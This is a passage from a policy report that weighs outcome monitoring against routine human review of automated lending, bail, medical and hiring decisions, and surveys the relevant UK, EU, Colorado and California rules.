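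Fixing the fault can take even longer, especially if the lender plans to bring back human review but has no reviewers. In comments on Colorado's new rules, the lenders' trade body AFSA (2026) wrote that a proper review function "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks", and asked for nine to twelve months to comply. AFSA had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it was arguing for more time. But if it is right, a lender that starts recruiting only after the alarm will make decisions about another 9,000 to 12,000 people before review resumes.

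Repayment records don't reveal wrongful refusals, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose the software starts misreading some salaries and refuses 50 extra people a month who would have repaid. The default rate among borrowers would hardly change, even over ten years. The lender could still notice in the first month that it had refused 45% of applicants instead of 40%, a larger jump than chance would normally produce. If the software also approved 50 extra risky applicants a month, the refusal rate would stay the same, and the lender would have to wait for the extra defaults. Those defaults would show that something was wrong with the approvals, but the lender would still have no outcomes for the 50 good applicants it refused.

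In a hospital, the delay can be much shorter. If a sepsis alert covers 1,000 patients a month and most outcomes are known within a week, it will cover only about 250 patients before the first results arrive. It may cover many more before the hospital can tell whether poor results are due to a faulty alert or to chance.

### Which decisions suit monitoring?

Whether outcome monitoring could replace routine review depends mostly on four features of the decision. Monitoring can measure both kinds of error only if outcomes are visible whichever way the decision goes. The longer outcomes take to appear, the older the evidence is. If mistakes are reversible, finding them late still helps the people affected. A large volume of decisions provides more data and makes review expensive, but it also exposes more people to mistakes before monitoring raises an alarm.

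The report's main examples compare as follows. The delays are typical, and each can vary a good deal.

| Decision | Visible outcomes | Delay | Can a mistake be undone? | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | Approved applicants only | One to two years | A refusal often can; a default harms the borrower for years | High |
| Bail | Released defendants only | Weeks to months | No, whether the mistake leads to jail or to a new crime | Moderate |
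| Sepsis alerts | Most patients, though treatment changes the outcome | Days | Unneeded treatment can stop; a death is final | High |
| Hiring | People hired only | Months to years | Rarely, once someone else has the job | High at the first screening |
| Welfare fraud | Investigated claims only | Months | Money can be repaid; an eviction is harder to reverse | Very high |

Sepsis alerts are best suited to outcome monitoring, because the doctor who receives each alert already decides what to do, so a hospital needs no separate committee to approve it. The hospital does need to account for the effect of treatment and for the possibility that some untested patients recorded as healthy were not. Bail decisions are least suited, because an error can keep a defendant in jail for months or endanger someone else, and monitoring can't undo that harm. A court should monitor its judges and tools, but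 it has a weak case for abolishing the bail hearing.

In lending and hiring, outcome monitoring can replace much of the checking of approvals and job offers, but not of rejections, whose outcomes stay hidden. In welfare-fraud detection, the agency investigates the claims its software flags, so it can count the false accusations but not the undetected fraud among other claimants. Monitoring could therefore protect individuals better here than in lending, where the hidden mistakes fall mostly on applicants. But this depends on the agency genuinely investigating each flagged claim. If it stops payments as soon as the software flags a claim and records everyone who doesn't object as a fraudster, some false accusations will be counted as confirmed fraud.

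Outcome monitoring could replace routine review more readily for temporary blocks on suspicious card payments than for any of the five. The bank texts the customer to ask whether the payment is genuine and releases it if the customer says yes. It quickly learns the outcome for most blocked payments and can reverse its mistakes within minutes. It also handles far too many payments for staff to check each one. Its fraud figures are less complete for the payments it lets through, since some customers never notice a fraud.

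Organisations that make few decisions have too little data to rely on outcome monitoring, but they can afford routine review. A lender with 20 applications a month might make 144 loans in a year and, at a 5% default rate, expect about 7 defaults. If the rate rose to 8%, it would expect 11 or 12, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### A mixed regime

An organisation can review only some of its decisions. Our lender could let its software decide most applications and spend some of the savings on finding the software's mistakes.

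Each month, the lender could approve 20 of its 400 refused applicants at random, after excluding anyone for whom a loan would be unlawful or clearly unaffordable. At the earlier figure of 500 per random loan, the year's 240 loans would cost 120,000. They would let the lender keep estimating the default rate among refused applicants who weren't excluded, although each result would still take a year or more to arrive.

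The lender can also use those loans to measure its reviewers. Before the lender reveals which applications won the draw, a reviewer records what they would have decided on each file. Of the 240 borrowers, about 180 will repay and 60 will default. If the reviewers would have approved 54 of those who repay and 1 of those who default, they are roughly as good as the break-even example assumed. If they would have approved the same 54 but also 18 of those who default, they are no better than approving 30% of files at random, and the lender shouldn't pay them to second-guess forecasts.

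Reviewers are more clearly useful for checking facts. Each month, the lender could have them check 40 of the remaining refusals, chosen at random, for mistakes such as a misread salary or somebody else's credit report. Random selection matters because appeals are a biased sample. People appeal when they know they can, have time, and expect to win, so few appeals may mean that the software is accurate or that applicants think appealing is hopeless. The lender still needs an appeals process as well, because it gives individuals a remedy that a random sample doesn't.

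The lender also needs causal monitoring, which estimates how its decisions change outcomes. It could do this by regularly repeating the earlier test, which randomly assigns the "high risk" label and the higher interest rate.

Finally, the lender should decide in advance what would make it restore full review. Reasonable triggers might include:

- 41 or more defaults among a month's 600 loans
- a change of more than 5 percentage points in the refusal rate from one month to the next
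- seven or more factual errors in a quarter's 120 sampled refusals, when the normal number is two or three
- a sharp rise in successful appeals

Seven factual errors would occur by chance only about once in 86 quarters if the usual error rate were 2%. Setting the thresholds beforehand matters more than their exact values, because a company that has saved money by dismissing its reviewers has a reason to explain an alarm away. The reviewers who check the monthly sample can train others if an alarm goes off, which partly answers AFSA's point about how long it takes to build a review function.

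This regime isn't necessarily cheaper than routine review. At 20 per review, checking all 400 refusals costs 8,000 a month, while the random loans alone cost 10,000. But the number of random loans doesn't have to grow with the number of applications. A lender with 100,000 applications a month would get almost the same precision from 20 random loans, while reviewing its 40,000 refusals would cost 800,000. It might still want more random loans so that it can compare groups of applicants.

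### Does a person have a claim to individual review?

The argument for replacing routine review starts from the fact that reviewers often miss errors, follow bad advice and overrule good advice. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can give false reassurance about a flawed system.

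People may also not use an option to intervene. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts how Amazon's software generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse workers in Baltimore. The company dismissed roughly 300 full-time staff for inefficiency in about a year, at a site with about 2,500. Amazon maintained that supervisors could override the process, but SmarterArticles points out that this leaves open how often anyone did so, and on what basis. The article also cites Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation", for systems where people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, and Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

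If review works like this, money spent on it does little for applicants. The lender could help more of them by using its outcome records to correct the software's rules for everybody.

Individual review can be justified even if reviewers predict no better than the algorithm. A wrongly refused applicant gains nothing from an audit that improves the system next year. They may also be the only person who knows that the salary on file is wrong, and monitoring totals gives them no chance to correct it. Crick treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as part of the system to be designed, alongside technical monitoring, because the person affected by a decision has a different interest from the person operating the software.

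Accuracy is only one purpose of human involvement. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the roles people play in automated systems, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, accepting responsibility or slowing a process down. Outcome monitoring can take over some of the error correction, but people are still needed to explain a refusal to the person who received it and to answer for the decision. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) describes human oversight as important but unreliable, and argues that its quality depends on relationships between people, including those between professionals and the people their decisions affect.

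One reply is that people have a claim to an accurate decision, and that a person who insists on a less accurate human reviewer is asking for something worse. This argument has some force when the dispute is about a forecast, but much less when it is about the facts in the file. It also doesn't answer an applicant who accepts the forecast but thinks the lender had no right to use some of the information behind it.

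The break-even rule can justify ending routine review without justifying an end to review on request. A person who wants their own case examined doesn't need the lender to examine everyone else's. If 20 of the 400 refused applicants asked for a thorough review costing 100 each, the lender would spend 2,000 a month, a quarter of the cost of briefly checking all 400. But some people with good grounds for a challenge won't make one, so the lender should also sample refusals.

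A review on request must be more than a formality. Crick quotes a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need the time and authority to act on that view.

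### What does current law require?

British law now comes close to this compromise. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's main rule on automated decisions with new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. In Colorado, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also gives people a qualified right to review on request. The EU and California have taken other approaches:

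| Law or guidance | Starts | Human review | Monitoring of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | 5 February 2026 | On request, for significant decisions made solely by automated means | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 72 | Delayed, probably to December 2027 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Required of providers |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly on a system's output | Not among the reported duties |
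| Colorado SB26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Developers must supply instructions for it |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Already in use | No general right for applicants | Expected for models within its scope |

In the United Kingdom, Article 22C applies when an organisation uses personal data to make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views on it, get human intervention and contest it. A lender may therefore drop routine review of ordinary loan applications if it provides these safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards",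 and notes that it isn't retroactive.

The boundary creates an odd incentive, because a lender that meaningfully involves a person in every decision doesn't have to give applicants Article 22C's right to a second look. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and add further safeguards. The ICO's guidance on the existing safeguards, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), was still a draft when the regulator updated it in March.

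**European Union.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most software for scoring people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. According to Crick's summary, effective oversight includes awareness of a system's limits and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and, where appropriate, the power to disregard, override or stop the system's output. Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to check every decision. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime.

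The EU law is therefore the only one of the four statutes in the table that combines human oversight with a duty to monitor performance. But "performance" can mean predictive accuracy, and a model can stay accurate while its use does harm, as in the radiotherapy example. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, describes a 16-month extension for insurers, which would suggest a new date of December 2027.

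California's SB 947 comes closest to requiring routine review, though only for discipline and dismissal, not hiring. SmarterArticles reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate. Workers can't sue under the law, and penalties run to $500 per violation.

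Colorado's right to review covers consequential decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and education. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not "default to the system output". People can also correct false personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. That limit matches the distinction between checking facts and second-guessing forecasts, although the reviewer may still override a decision based on a forecast.

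The statute has large exceptions. It excludes fraud-prevention technology and most decisions by health organisations covered by federal privacy law, and it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate insurance law. A company must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's newly adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request and cover existing loans as well as new applications.

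*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes the rules in more detail. A company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without using AI. If a recruiter sees a candidate's AI score before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of an independent review, including a decision that went against the system's output. Such a decision shows that the recruiter was willing to disagree with the system, but not that the recruiter was right. An employer could produce this kind of evidence by overruling good advice.

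Staney adds that the rules, adopted on 19 November, are not yet final. In a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

Colorado has moved away from checking whole systems. SB26-189 replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to GLACIS (2026), a guide for businesses, the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Deployers must keep records for at least three years, but only those needed to show that they complied. They don't have to record whether their decisions turned out well.

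American bank supervisors have long asked for something closer to an outcome-based audit. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they told banks to monitor their models continually and compare the models' outputs with actual outcomes. Monitaur reports that newer guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, it may not cover an AI agent that handles loan applications, though it still covers an ordinary credit-scoring model.

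Neither these laws nor the 2011 guidance specifically requires an organisation to estimate the outcomes it can't see. The British and Colorado rights apply to refused applicants, who are missing from repayment records, but a reviewer who upholds a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Comparing a bank model's predictions with actual outcomes covers only the loans the bank made. A lender could therefore follow both kinds of rule and still not know how many of its 400 refused applicants would have repaid.
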